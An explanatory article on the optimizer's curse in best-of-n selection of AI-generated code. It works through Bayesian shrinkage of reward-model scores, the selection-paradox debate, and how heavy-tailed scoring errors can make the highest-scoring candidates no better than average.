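# Discounting the scores of AI-generated candidates when the tail of the scoring error is unknown

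## Why the highest-scoring candidate disappoints

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than its estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In the business decisions they studied, a company picks the investment with the highest forecast earnings and, on average, earns less than its analysts forecast. The same thing happens when an AI system produces many answers to one question, a second model scores them, and the user takes the answer with the top score. That score is too high on average, so the user should discount it. The right discount depends on how often the scoring model makes very large errors, which users seldom know.

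Suppose a programmer asks a language model for a function that reads dates out of text, and the model writes 100 versions, or *candidates*. A reward model, which is trained to score another model's outputs, scores each candidate, and the programmer installs the one with the highest score. Drawing n candidates, scoring them all and taking the top one is usually called *best-of-n*, and here n is 100. A candidate's *true quality* is its value by the standard the programmer cares about, such as the share of dates it will read correctly in use. Its *score* is the reward model's estimate of its true quality. The *scoring error*, or error, is the score minus the true quality, so a positive error makes a program look better than it is.

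In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that scores programs without running them. They tested it on programs whose correctness they had already checked by execution. Correct programs scored 10.94 on average, on the model's own arbitrary scale, and incorrect ones 3.77. Given one correct and one incorrect program at random, the model scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. But the top scorer in a group of candidates was correct only 79.8% of the time, so a user who treats a top score as a guarantee will be wrong about one time in five. Some of those failures may come from groups that held no correct program.

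Selection is still worth doing. In *SWE-World*, a 2026 study of software agents, a verifier model ranked eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Submitting the top-ranked attempt solved 68.2% of the tasks, compared with 55.0% for a single attempt. So the candidate chosen by best-of-n selection is usually better than a random one, though worse than its score suggests.

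### Why unbiased scores do not help

Smith and Winkler begin with three options whose true values are all zero. Each option's estimate is its true value plus an error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are unbiased, so if you pick an option before seeing them, its estimate will be zero on average. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of which is error. Smith and Winkler call the average gap between the winner's estimate and its true value the expected disappointment.

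The winner's average overestimate grows with the number of options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces figures of 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook passage by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that puts it at around 2 for 30 options. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for 100. In the date function example, if all 100 programs read 60% of dates correctly and the reward model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the winning score will average about 85%.

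The highest-scoring program's score tends to overstate its quality, even when the reward model's errors are unbiased. "Unbiased" means that a program's score, averaged over all the errors the reward model might have made, equals its true quality. This holds for a program the programmer picks before scoring, but the winner is picked for its high score, which is partly due to a large positive error. A program with an equally large negative error ends up near the bottom of the list, so its error doesn't offset the winner's.

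The proof is short, and it does not need normal errors. Call the candidate with the top score W and the truly best candidate B. Then, whatever the errors happen to be,

score(W) − quality(W) ≥ score(W) − quality(B) ≥ score(B) − quality(B).

The first step holds because B is at least as good as W, and the second because W's score is at least as high as B's. The identity of B does not depend on the scores, so the last expression averages to zero over the errors. The first expression, the disappointment, therefore averages at least zero. The average disappointment is zero only if the best candidate always gets the top score.

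The programmer needs the expected true quality of a program given its score, which statisticians call the *posterior mean*. Computing it requires a *prior*, the distribution of true quality assumed before seeing the score. If nearly all programs from this language model read between 50% and 70% of dates correctly, then a program that scores 95% is more likely to have a true quality of 65% and a large positive error than a true quality of 95%. Smith and Winkler propose choosing by posterior mean, which removes the disappointment on average if the prior and the error distribution are right.

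Even without any correction, the curse is smaller when the candidates share errors, because a shared error moves every score together and doesn't affect which one wins. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each of whose estimates is too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chooser will take it. If the two errors are always the same, the winning estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. A hundred programs written by one language model will have much in common, so the figure of 2.5 standard deviations should apply only to the part of the error that differs from program to program.

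### When the candidates really differ

Disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with standard normal errors, and increased Δ in steps. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures they had published in 2006.

| Separation Δ | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
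|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Disappointment falls as the options get further apart, because a clearly better option wins on merit and its error is as likely to be negative as positive. But it falls much more slowly than the original paper's figures implied. With options one standard deviation apart, the corrected figure is 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the paper. The original figures wrongly suggested that modest differences between candidates nearly eliminate disappointment.

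Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation model and don't explain it further. The wrong numbers equal, to within about a hundredth, the winner's estimate minus the true value of the *best* option. This is easy to confuse with disappointment, which is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the option *chosen*.

### A wrong forecast and a wrong choice

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two quantities in the setting of marketing experiments, where a firm tests several treatments and deploys the one with the best average result. They connect them with an identity. In the terms used here:

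disappointment = (top score − quality of the best candidate) + (quality of the best candidate − quality of the chosen one).

The last bracket is the regret, the quality lost by choosing the wrong candidate. At a separation of 1.0 in the table, regret accounts for about 0.32 of the 0.54 disappointment, and the other term accounts for the remaining 0.22. Disappointment is largest when all three options are equal, even though regret is then zero because no option is wrong.

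Selecting on scores can produce a wrong forecast, when the winner delivers less than its score, and a wrong choice, when another candidate would have delivered more. The forecast can be badly wrong even when the choice is as good as the evidence allows. Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the optimizer may be deciding perfectly well, and that the "curse" is only that a naive estimate of the result will be too optimistic. If the errors are normal and equally large for every candidate, and the same prior applies to all of them, discounting pulls all the scores toward the same average without changing their order. Heavy tails, however, can change the order. In simulated experiments by Berman and colleagues, uncorrected averages were the best guide to which treatment to deploy, but they forecast the chosen treatment's result poorly unless the treatments differed a lot.

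A wrong forecast can still lead to a bad decision later. Suppose the programmer already has a function that reads 75% of dates correctly. The new winner looks better because it scored 85%, but it reads only 60% correctly, so the programmer replaces the old function with a worse one. The mistake comes from comparing an inflated score with a figure that selection had not inflated. Ranking the 100 candidates by score did no harm, since they were all equally good.

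When some scores have larger errors than others, the ranking can also be wrong. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post made up a game with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, which is accurate to within about one coin. The other nine are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and these labels can be off by up to 20 in either direction. The box labeled 60 looks best, but each of the nine holds 45 coins, so the box labeled 50 is the best choice.

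In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal (2026) simulated the same contrast ten thousand times with imaginary charities, whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. When all 30 charities had errors with a standard deviation of 50, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, but the top-ranked charity was truly the best in a narrow majority of runs, and picking it remained the right policy. Then titotal made the errors four times as large for half of the charities, without changing how good they were. One of these "speculative" charities now had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong pick. A donor who ignored them and picked the highest estimate among the well-measured charities saved nearly twice as many lives. This kind of failure occurs, roughly, when reliability varies enough from option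 to option, according to a commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* who summarizes a 2012 paper by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu. Reward models plausibly meet this condition, because they are probably more reliable on programs like those in their training data than on strange ones, and a large n turns up more strange ones.

### Light and heavy tails

The size of the effect in AI practice depends on where the error comes from. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined public leaderboards, which rank language models by the share of test tasks they solve. Their snapshot of SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2%. They estimate that luck in the selection of tasks contributed 0.9 points to that top score. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than this. The overstatement is far larger with fewer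 test items. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite whenever it scored better. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Both the selection in each round and the reuse of the same items across rounds contributed to that gap.

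In both of these cases the score is an average over test items, so adding items shrinks the error, and no single item can move the average very far. A reward model's error need not behave like that. It comes from whatever the model failed to learn about programs, so scoring the same program again will generally repeat the mistake, and the error has no obvious upper limit. Zhu and colleagues warn that a reward model may give unpredictably high scores to code that looks plausible but breaks the language's syntax. They used a syntax check in training to filter out such code, but other plausible-looking failures will pass that check.

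The *tail* of a distribution describes how quickly values become rare as they get more extreme. With a *light tail*, they become rare at least exponentially fast, as in the normal distribution. With a *heavy tail*, they become rare more slowly, as in the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is symmetric and bell-shaped like the normal.

| Distribution of the error | Chance of an error above 4 units | Chance of an error above 6 units |
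|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in a billion |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1 in 71 | 1 in 216 |
| The same Student-t, rescaled to standard deviation 1 | 1 in 324 | 1 in 1,050 |

Going from 4 units to 6 makes a normal error about 32,000 times rarer but the unscaled Student-t error only three times rarer. The unscaled Student-t has a standard deviation of about 1.7, which would make the comparison unfair, so the bottom row rescales it. The contrast is smaller after rescaling but still enormous.

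If a programmer has 100 candidate programs and their scoring errors are independent and normal, the chance that at least one error exceeds 6 units is about one in ten million. If the errors instead follow the unscaled Student-t, the chance is 37%, and a program with an error that large will very likely get the highest score. The two distributions look much alike in the middle of the range, where nearly all errors fall, so a programmer who has checked a few dozen scores against the truth may be unable to tell which one the reward model's errors follow.

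After setting out Smith and Winkler's remedy, Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. Earlier programs by the same model often give some idea of how good the next ones will be, which helps in choosing the prior. The tail of the scoring error is harder to estimate, because past checks are least likely to have caught the errors that matter most. This leaves open how large the discount on the top score should be when that tail is unknown.

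## Computing the discount when quality and error are both normal

The discount is easiest to compute when true quality and scoring error both have known normal distributions. The posterior mean then has a simple formula, and many practical corrections start from it.

### The shrinkage factor

Suppose the true quality q of a language model's programs is normal with mean m and variance τ². Each program's score s is its quality plus an error, which is independent of the quality and normal with mean 0 and variance σ². Before the programmer sees a score, the density of q is proportional to exp(−(q − m)²/2τ²). For a program of quality q, the density of s is proportional to exp(−(s − q)²/2σ²). Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities, and the product is again normal in q. Its mean is the value of q that minimizes

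(q − m)²/τ² + (s − q)²/σ².

Setting the derivative to zero and solving for q gives

posterior mean = m + k(s − m), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The number k is the *shrinkage factor*, the fraction of a score's distance from the average that remains after the correction. The discount is the rest of that distance, (1 − k)(s − m). Scores have a total variance of τ² + σ², and k is also the share of this variance due to real differences in quality. If that share is a fifth, then on average a fifth of a program's lead over the others is real.

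In the date function example, nearly all programs read between 50% and 70% of dates correctly, which roughly fits a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 5. The reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 10. So k = 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, and a program that scores 95% has an expected quality of 60 + 0.2 × 35 = 67%. Low scores move up by the same rule, so a program that scores 40% has an expected quality of 56%. The standard deviation of quality given the score is √(τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²)), about 4.5 points here, so for the program that scores 95%, a true quality of 95% would be more than six standard deviations above the expected 67%.

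### The best of 100

Now let quality and error both have variance 1, and let the average quality be 0. Then k is 1/2, and scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 independent normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Half of that is quality, so the winner's expected quality is 1.77 and its expected error is also 1.77. The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives:

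| Number of candidates | Expected top score | Expected quality of the winner | Expected quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Drawing more candidates still raises the winner's expected quality. In every row, that quality is 71% of the expected quality with a perfect scorer. This fraction is √k, so it depends on the scorer's accuracy and not on n.

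The raw disappointment grows from 1.09 with ten candidates to 2.72 with ten thousand because larger pools tend to have higher top scores, and higher scores get larger discounts. The discount for a given score does not depend on the size of the pool, since n does not appear in the formula for k. A score of 3.55 has an expected quality of 1.77 whether it was the best of 10 or the best of 100. A pool of 100 contains a score of at least 3.55 about 46% of the time, and a pool of 10 only about 6% of the time.

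Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, checked this by simulation. Each run had ten drugs, with a variance of 1 in their true effects and 4 in the measurement error, so k was 0.2. In 500 runs Senn picked one drug at random, and in another 500 he picked the drug with the highest measurement. He fitted a line predicting true effect from measured effect in each group. The slopes were 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners. At any given measurement, a winner was as good on average as a drug picked at random.

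Senn explains that a known prior already describes every drug that could have been in the experiment. Using it amounts to comparing one drug with infinitely many others, so nine more measurements add no information. Likewise, a programmer who knows the distribution of program quality learns nothing about one program from the scores of the other 99.

### When some scores are more reliable than others

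Discounting can change the choice when the errors differ in size. Keep the quality variance at 1 and the mean at 0, and compare two candidates:

- Candidate A scores 3, with an error standard deviation of 2. Its shrinkage factor is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so its expected quality is 0.6.
- Candidate B scores 2, with an error standard deviation of 0.5. Its shrinkage factor is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so its expected quality is 1.6.

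A has the higher raw score, but B has the higher posterior mean by a wide margin. A would need a score above 8 to overtake B, and under these assumptions a candidate like A scores that high about once in 5,800 draws. The errors in titotal's charity simulation had the same proportions, so a donor should have kept 20% of a speculative charity's lead over the average and 80% of a well-measured charity's lead.

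When all candidates share the same prior and error variance, discounting their scores never changes their ranking, but it matters when the user compares the winner with something outside the pool. The new date function that scored 85% has an expected quality of 65%, so the programmer should keep the old one, which reads 75% of dates correctly.

Applying one prior to every candidate also assumes that a candidate's quality is unrelated to the size of its error, which may be false for research ideas. If unusual ideas are both harder to score and better on average, shrinking their scores heavily toward the overall average undervalues them, and they need a prior with a higher mean.

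### Why posterior means do not disappoint

Smith and Winkler's remedy in *The optimizer's curse*, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", is to choose by posterior mean. This removes the expected disappointment if the prior and the error distribution are right. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that does not require normal distributions. The rule uses only the scores, so any given set of scores determines the choice. Given those scores, the chosen candidate's expected quality is by definition its posterior mean, so the expected disappointment is zero. This holds for every possible set of scores, and therefore on average over all of them.

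This argument does not apply to raw scores, even unbiased ones. An unbiased score is correct on average for a given true quality, but the chooser knows only the scores and so needs estimates that are correct on average given those scores. A passage from Smith and Winkler's paper, quoted by a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, describes this as a matter of "proper conditioning".

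Smith and Winkler's proof concerns the forecast, but *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that the choice of candidate also improves. For each set of scores, the rule picks the candidate with the highest expected quality, so no other rule using the same scores can do better on average. Ranking by raw score does worse on average if it sometimes picks a different candidate.

Another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjustment only produces new estimates with the same problem. The proof shows that this is not so when the prior is correct, but the objection has merit when the prior is wrong. Suppose the programmer in the best-of-100 example thinks the variance of quality is 4 when it is really 1. Then k is 0.8 and the forecast for the winner averages 2.84, but the winner's quality still averages 1.77, so more than half of the original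 disappointment remains. If the programmer instead thinks the variance is 0.25, k is 0.2 and the forecast averages 0.71, which is too low by about as much. Neither mistake changes which candidate wins, because all 100 have the same k. A wrong prior can change the winner when the candidates' error variances differ.

A very wide prior makes k nearly 1 and leaves the scores almost unchanged. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes this as puzzling, since the adjusted estimates are supposed to be free of disappointment and the raw scores are not. There is no contradiction if quality really varies that widely, because the best candidate then nearly always gets the top score and there is little disappointment to remove. But people tend to assume a wide prior because they are unsure, rather than because the options really differ that much. In that case, some of the disappointment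 remains after the correction.

A user who picks the winner with one score can forecast its quality with a second score instead of the prior. The forecast is right on average if the second score's error is unbiased and independent of the first score's error. The two scores can't come from running the same reward model twice, because their errors would not be independent.

### Estimating the prior from the candidates themselves

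Smith and Winkler also offer a hierarchical version of their remedy for a chooser who is unsure of the prior's mean and variance. The chooser puts a prior on both and updates it using the scores. Each score then shrinks toward a weighted average of the chooser's initial guess at the mean and the candidates' average score.

Suppose the programmer asks for a function that reads dates in an unfamiliar format. The programmer guesses that the average program will read 60% of dates correctly, with a standard deviation of 10 points on that guess. As before, the standard deviation is 5 points for quality across programs and 10 points for the errors. The model writes 100 programs, and their scores average 45%. This average has a variance of (25 + 100)/100 = 1.25 around the true mean, compared with 100 for the initial guess, so it gets about 99% of the weight, and the revised mean is 45.2%. A program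 that scores 85% now has an expected quality of about 53%, compared with 65% under the initial guess. With only three programs and the same average, the observed average would have had 71% of the weight, and the expected quality would have been 56.5%.

The number of candidates affects the discount here because a larger pool provides more information about the mean. Senn (2013), in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, points out that a hierarchical prior partly restores the common intuition that the other candidates should matter.

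The variance of quality is harder to learn. The variance of the scores is the variance of quality plus the variance of the error, so a programmer who knows the error variance can subtract it. If the 100 scores have a variance of 125 and the errors account for 100, the estimated variance of quality is the remaining 25. But a variance estimated from 100 scores is uncertain, in this case by about 18. The estimate of 25 could easily have been 7 or 43, which would have made the shrinkage factor k 0.07 or 0.30. When most of the variation is error, one batch of candidates is not enough to estimate k precisely.

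The calculation for the new date format also assumes that the errors are independent. If the reward model underrates every program written for the unfamiliar format, the low average partly reflects a shared error. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, derived the posterior mean when qualities and errors each have a shared part. When the shared part is a larger fraction of quality than of error, low scores elsewhere in the batch lower the estimate for each candidate, as in the example. When it is a larger fraction of error, low scores elsewhere raise the estimate, because they suggest that the scorer underrated the whole batch. If the fractions are equal, the estimate depends only on the candidate's own score.

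### Does selection need its own correction?

These formulas include no adjustment for the fact that the candidate won, and the statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that they shouldn't. The posterior distribution already accounts for all the scores, which determine the winner, so knowing which candidate won adds no information. A Bayesian can therefore treat the winner like a candidate picked in advance. Most other statisticians do correct for selection. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (Rasines and Young, 2020) reviews the dispute.

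Dawid's argument requires the user to keep all the scores, but a best-of-n service might return only the winning program and its score. Lu and Deng calculated the effect for ten options with independent errors of variance 4 and qualities of variance 1, where half of the quality variance was shared by all ten. If the user ignores the selection, a score of 3.25 implies an expected quality of 0.65. Knowing that the score was the highest of ten lowers this to 0.40, because a high score is much weaker evidence that the whole group is good when it comes from the best of ten than when it comes from a random member. If the errors had been shared more than the qualities, ignoring the selection would have made the estimate too low.

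Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, raised a deeper objection, extending earlier work by Micha Mandel and Yosef Rinott. In his example, students' true ability has mean 0 and variance 1, their exam scores have an error variance of 1, and a college admits those who score above 0. A professor there meets a student who scored 1. The student's expected ability is 0.5, the usual shrinkage by half, and the admission rule does not change it.

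Now imagine a high school teacher who must assess every student in the class, but only on the basis of a passing score. In effect each student retakes the exam until the score is above 0. Weak students end up with passing scores too, so a score of 1 is poor evidence of ability, and the student's expected ability is only 0.10. To get this figure, Yekutieli divides the usual posterior density at each level of ability by the probability that a student of that ability passes:

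adjusted posterior(q) ∝ prior(q) × density of s given q ÷ probability of selection given q.

The division gives more weight to low abilities, which rarely pass on any one attempt.

The two cases differ in what is redrawn after a failure. At the college, each new score comes with a new student, and weak students mostly drop out of the sample, whereas at the high school the student stays the same and only the score is new. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to online experiments at Meta. The posterior needs no extra correction if a company tests many different product changes and launches the successful ones, but it does need one if the company tests a single change to a recommender system several times and counts only the successful tests.

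Ordinary best-of-n selection resembles the college, since every candidate is a new draw with its own quality. It would resemble the high school if a user kept submitting the same program to a scorer whose scores vary from run to run, and recorded a score only when it was high enough.

The classification is not always obvious. Yekutieli thinks that Senn's drugs belong with the high school students, because each drug's effect is a constant of nature. With two drugs measured at 0 and 2, the better-looking one has an expected effect of 0.4 by Senn's method and 0.164 by Yekutieli's. Rasines and Young reply that nobody can tell which case applies without specifying how the sampling works, and they recommend the adjusted posterior as a precaution. The sampling is specified for best-of-n, because the model writes new candidates for each task. The user wants forecasts that are right on average across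 tasks, so Dawid's argument holds, provided the prior is right.

That proviso matters more after selection than before it. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 effects, most of them tiny, and selected the 932 with the most extreme measurements. He computed intervals that should contain the true effect 95% of the time. With the correct prior, they contained 95.3% of the selected effects. With a flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely, they contained 95.1% of all the effects but only 65.4% of the selected ones. Dawid had anticipated such failures and blamed them on the prior. Rasines and Young explain that a flat prior puts most of its weight on very large effects, for which selection hardly matters, so choosing it amounts to assuming that no discount is necessary.

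Even a correct prior guarantees accuracy only on average. Rasines and Young simulated an analyst who has the right prior but reports only positive measurements. The analyst's intervals were badly off for options with true values well below zero, including values that still passed the filter 13% of the time. Better results for other options made up for this. A user who selects programs for thousands of tasks can accept accuracy that holds only on average, but the worst of the selected programs will still be worse than their discounted scores.

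### The same fraction at every score

The normal model keeps the same fraction of every score's distance from the average. With an average of 0 and both variances equal to 1, a score of 3 becomes 1.5, a score of 10 becomes 5 and a score of 30 becomes 15. As Mudd and colleagues point out for estimators with a single shrinkage factor, the discount grows in proportion to the score and has no upper limit. The discounted score has no upper limit either, so a candidate can always look better by scoring higher.

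The formula estimates quality as half the score because the tails of a normal distribution fall so quickly. A score of 10 could come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or from an average candidate with an error of 10. Under the normal model, the first combination is about 70 billion times more likely. The same model implies that a score of 10 should appear about once in a trillion candidates. A programmer who finds one among 100 has better reason to doubt that the errors are normal than to believe that the program's quality is 5.

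## How heavy tails change the discount

A score of 10 is no longer surprising if the reward model occasionally makes a very large error. Suppose that 99 scores in 100 have the same normal error as before, and the remaining one has an error that is typically ten times as large. Low scores are then worth almost exactly what they were under the normal model, but high scores lose nearly all their value, and over a certain range a higher score predicts a worse program.

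### A reward model that is badly wrong once in a hundred times

Let true quality be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With probability 0.99, the error is also normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With probability 0.01, its standard deviation is 10, and we call the error *wild*. A program's chance of getting a wild error does not depend on its quality. The programmer sees the score but not whether the error is wild.

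If the programmer knew the kind of error, the usual shrinkage formula would apply. An ordinary error gives k = 1/(1 + 1), so a program that scores s has an expected quality of s/2. A wild error gives k = 1/(1 + 100), so the expected quality is s/101, which is close to the average whatever the score. Without that knowledge, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the two, where w is the probability that a program with this score has a wild error:

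posterior mean = (1 − w) × s/2 + w × s/101.

Bayes' rule supplies w. Scores with an ordinary error have a variance of 2, and scores with a wild error have a variance of 101. Multiplying the prior odds of a wild error by the ratio of the two normal densities gives

w/(1 − w) = (0.01/0.99) × √(2/101) × exp(s²/4 − s²/202) ≈ 0.0014 × exp(0.245s²).

The odds of a wild error are about 1 to 700 for a program with an average score. They grow exponentially with the square of the score and become even at a score of about 5.2.

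| Score | Chance that the error is wild | Expected quality | Expected quality if no errors were wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 7% | 1.87 | 2.00 |
| 4.3 | 12% | 1.90 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 39% | 1.53 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.34 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 0.08 | 4.00 |

Expected quality peaks at 1.90, near a score of 4.3, and then falls sharply. A program that scores 6 has an expected quality of 0.34, about the same as one that scores 0.67. A program that scores 4 has an expected quality of 1.87, so choosing the higher-scoring of the two gives a lower expected quality.

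With ordinary errors alone, about one in 900 pools of 100 programs would contain a score above 6. With wild errors included, about one in four does. Under the normal model, discounting would not change the ranking, because all 100 programs have the same prior and the same error distribution. Here it does change the ranking, because expected quality no longer always rises with the score.

An expected value can also hide how uncertain the programmer should be. A program that scores 5 has a 61% chance of an ordinary error, in which case its quality is around 2.5, and a 39% chance of a wild error, in which case the program is probably average. Its expected quality of 1.53 doesn't describe either case very well.

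Measuring the error variance correctly does not solve the problem, because no single shrinkage factor works for scores of both 2 and 6. The overall error variance is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, so a programmer who assumed normal errors with that variance would use a shrinkage factor of k = 1/2.99, or about a third. The estimate for a score of 2 would then be 0.67, which is too low, and the estimate for a score of 6 would be 2.01, about six times the correct value.

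### What one more unit of error costs

The collapse is easier to understand when quality has only two values. Suppose half of all programs work and have quality 1, and the other half fail and have quality 0. One program scores 6. If it works, its error is 5, and if it fails, its error is 6. Since working and failing programs are equally common, the odds that it works depend only on how much rarer an error of 6 is than an error of 5. They equal the density of the error at 5 divided by the density at 6.

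With normal errors of standard deviation 1, an error of 6 is 245 times rarer, so the program almost certainly works. With Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom) it is only 1.9 times rarer, so the score is weak evidence. The Laplace distribution lies between them. Its density falls by the same factor with every additional unit, and with a scale of 1 that factor is 2.7. At a score of 30 the comparison is between errors of 29 and 30. The factor is then about 6 trillion for the normal, still 2.7 for the Laplace, and 1.14 for the Student-t. The chance that a program works is therefore:

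| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 73% | 53% |

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general version. They assume that quality has an upper and a lower limit and that the error is independent of quality. They measure the cost of additional error by the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls:

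ψ(t) = −(d/dt) log p(t).

If we credit a candidate with one more unit of quality, error has to account for one unit less of its score. For a candidate with a very high score s, the smaller error is more likely by a factor of about exp(ψ(s)). For normal errors with variance σ², ψ(t) is t/σ², which grows without limit. For Laplace errors with scale b, it is constant at 1/b. For Student-t errors with ν degrees of freedom, it is (ν + 1)t/(ν + t²), which shrinks toward zero as t grows.

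Let λ be the value that ψ approaches for very large errors. The theorem is that, as the score grows, expected quality approaches

E[q exp(λq)] / E[exp(λq)],

an average over the prior in which each quality q gets extra weight exp(λq). Under normal errors λ is infinite, all the weight goes to the highest possible quality, and an extreme score identifies the best candidates. Under Laplace errors λ is positive and finite, and expected quality levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum. Under Student-t, log-normal or Pareto errors (a Pareto distribution has a power-law tail), λ is zero. All qualities then keep their original weights, and a candidate with an extreme score is worth no more than one picked at random.

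As the score rises, expected quality returns to the average slowly. For Student-t errors, Gui and colleagues show that the remaining advantage over the average is roughly (ν + 1) times the variance of quality, divided by the score s. In the example with working and failing programs, this is 1/s. A score of 10 should add about 10 percentage points to the base rate of 50%, and a score of 30 about 3 points, in line with the table.

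They also identify exactly which error distributions allow a higher score to lower expected quality. If ψ never falls as the error grows, expected quality never falls as the score grows, whatever the prior. If ψ falls anywhere, then for some pair of possible qualities, expected quality falls as the score grows over some range.

In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues varied the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95. With normal errors, the winner's expected quality kept rising as the pool grew, at every correlation. With Student-t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, it eventually fell at every correlation, though later and by less when the correlation was higher. With 30 degrees of freedom, it didn't fall within 512 candidates, although the theorem implies that it would in larger pools. Scores can therefore track quality closely for most candidates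 and still be useless for choosing among the top-scoring ones.

If a normal error has even a very rare heavy-tailed component, expected quality eventually returns to the average as the score rises. The mixture in the example with wild errors behaves like a heavy tail at any score a programmer is likely to see, but its tail is ultimately normal because both of its components are normal. Expected quality falls to a low near a score of 7.5 and then rises slowly as s/101. A program would need a score of about 192 to have the same expected quality as one that scored 4.3, and 192 is 19 standard deviations out even for programs with wild errors.

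Making wild errors rarer delays the collapse surprisingly little:

| Frequency of wild errors | Score with the highest expected quality | Expected quality at that score | Expected quality at a score of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.3 | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.36 | 1.56 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.9 | 2.76 | 2.74 |

Each tenfold reduction in the rate of wild errors moves the peak by only about 0.8, because the odds of a wild error grow so quickly with the score. But the value of a score of 6 depends heavily on whether wild errors occur once in a hundred scores or once in ten thousand, and a programmer who has checked a few dozen scores cannot tell which.

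### When the score and the prior disagree

Bayesian statisticians studied this problem long before reward models existed, as a conflict between a measurement and a prior that makes the measurement very unlikely. Bruno de Finetti observed in 1961 that heavy-tailed distributions resolve such conflicts differently than normal distributions do. Philip Dawid established conditions under which this happens in 1973, and Anthony O'Hagan found conditions that are easier to check in 1979. Andrade and O'Hagan review that work and simplify the conditions further in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (2006).

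Their theorem allows quality to be unbounded. Suppose the density of the error is continuous, falls smoothly in its tails, and decays like a power of the error's size, t^−ρ, as a Student-t density does with ρ equal to the degrees of freedom plus one. If the prior has a light tail, or falls like t^−c with c greater than ρ + 1, then the whole posterior distribution, not only its mean, returns to the prior as the score grows. The programmer therefore learns almost nothing about the program from an extreme enough score.

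Conversely, if the prior has the heavier tail, the programmer should take an extreme score almost at face value. When the two sources of information conflict strongly, the one with the heavier tail loses its influence. If both tails are normal, the posterior is a compromise between the prior and the score, as when the normal model put the quality of a program that scores 10 at 5.

The discount is much smaller if quality and error swap roles in the example with wild errors. In this version, all the errors have standard deviation 1, and one program in a hundred comes from a distribution of quality with standard deviation 10, so a few programs are far better or worse than the rest. The score is still the sum of the same two distributions, so the arithmetic carries over with quality and error exchanged. At a score of 6, the expected error is now 0.34 and the expected quality is 5.66, up from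 0.34 in the original example.

| Score | Expected quality if 1% of errors are wild | Expected quality if 1% of programs are exceptional |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.87 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 3.47 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 5.66 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 7.92 |

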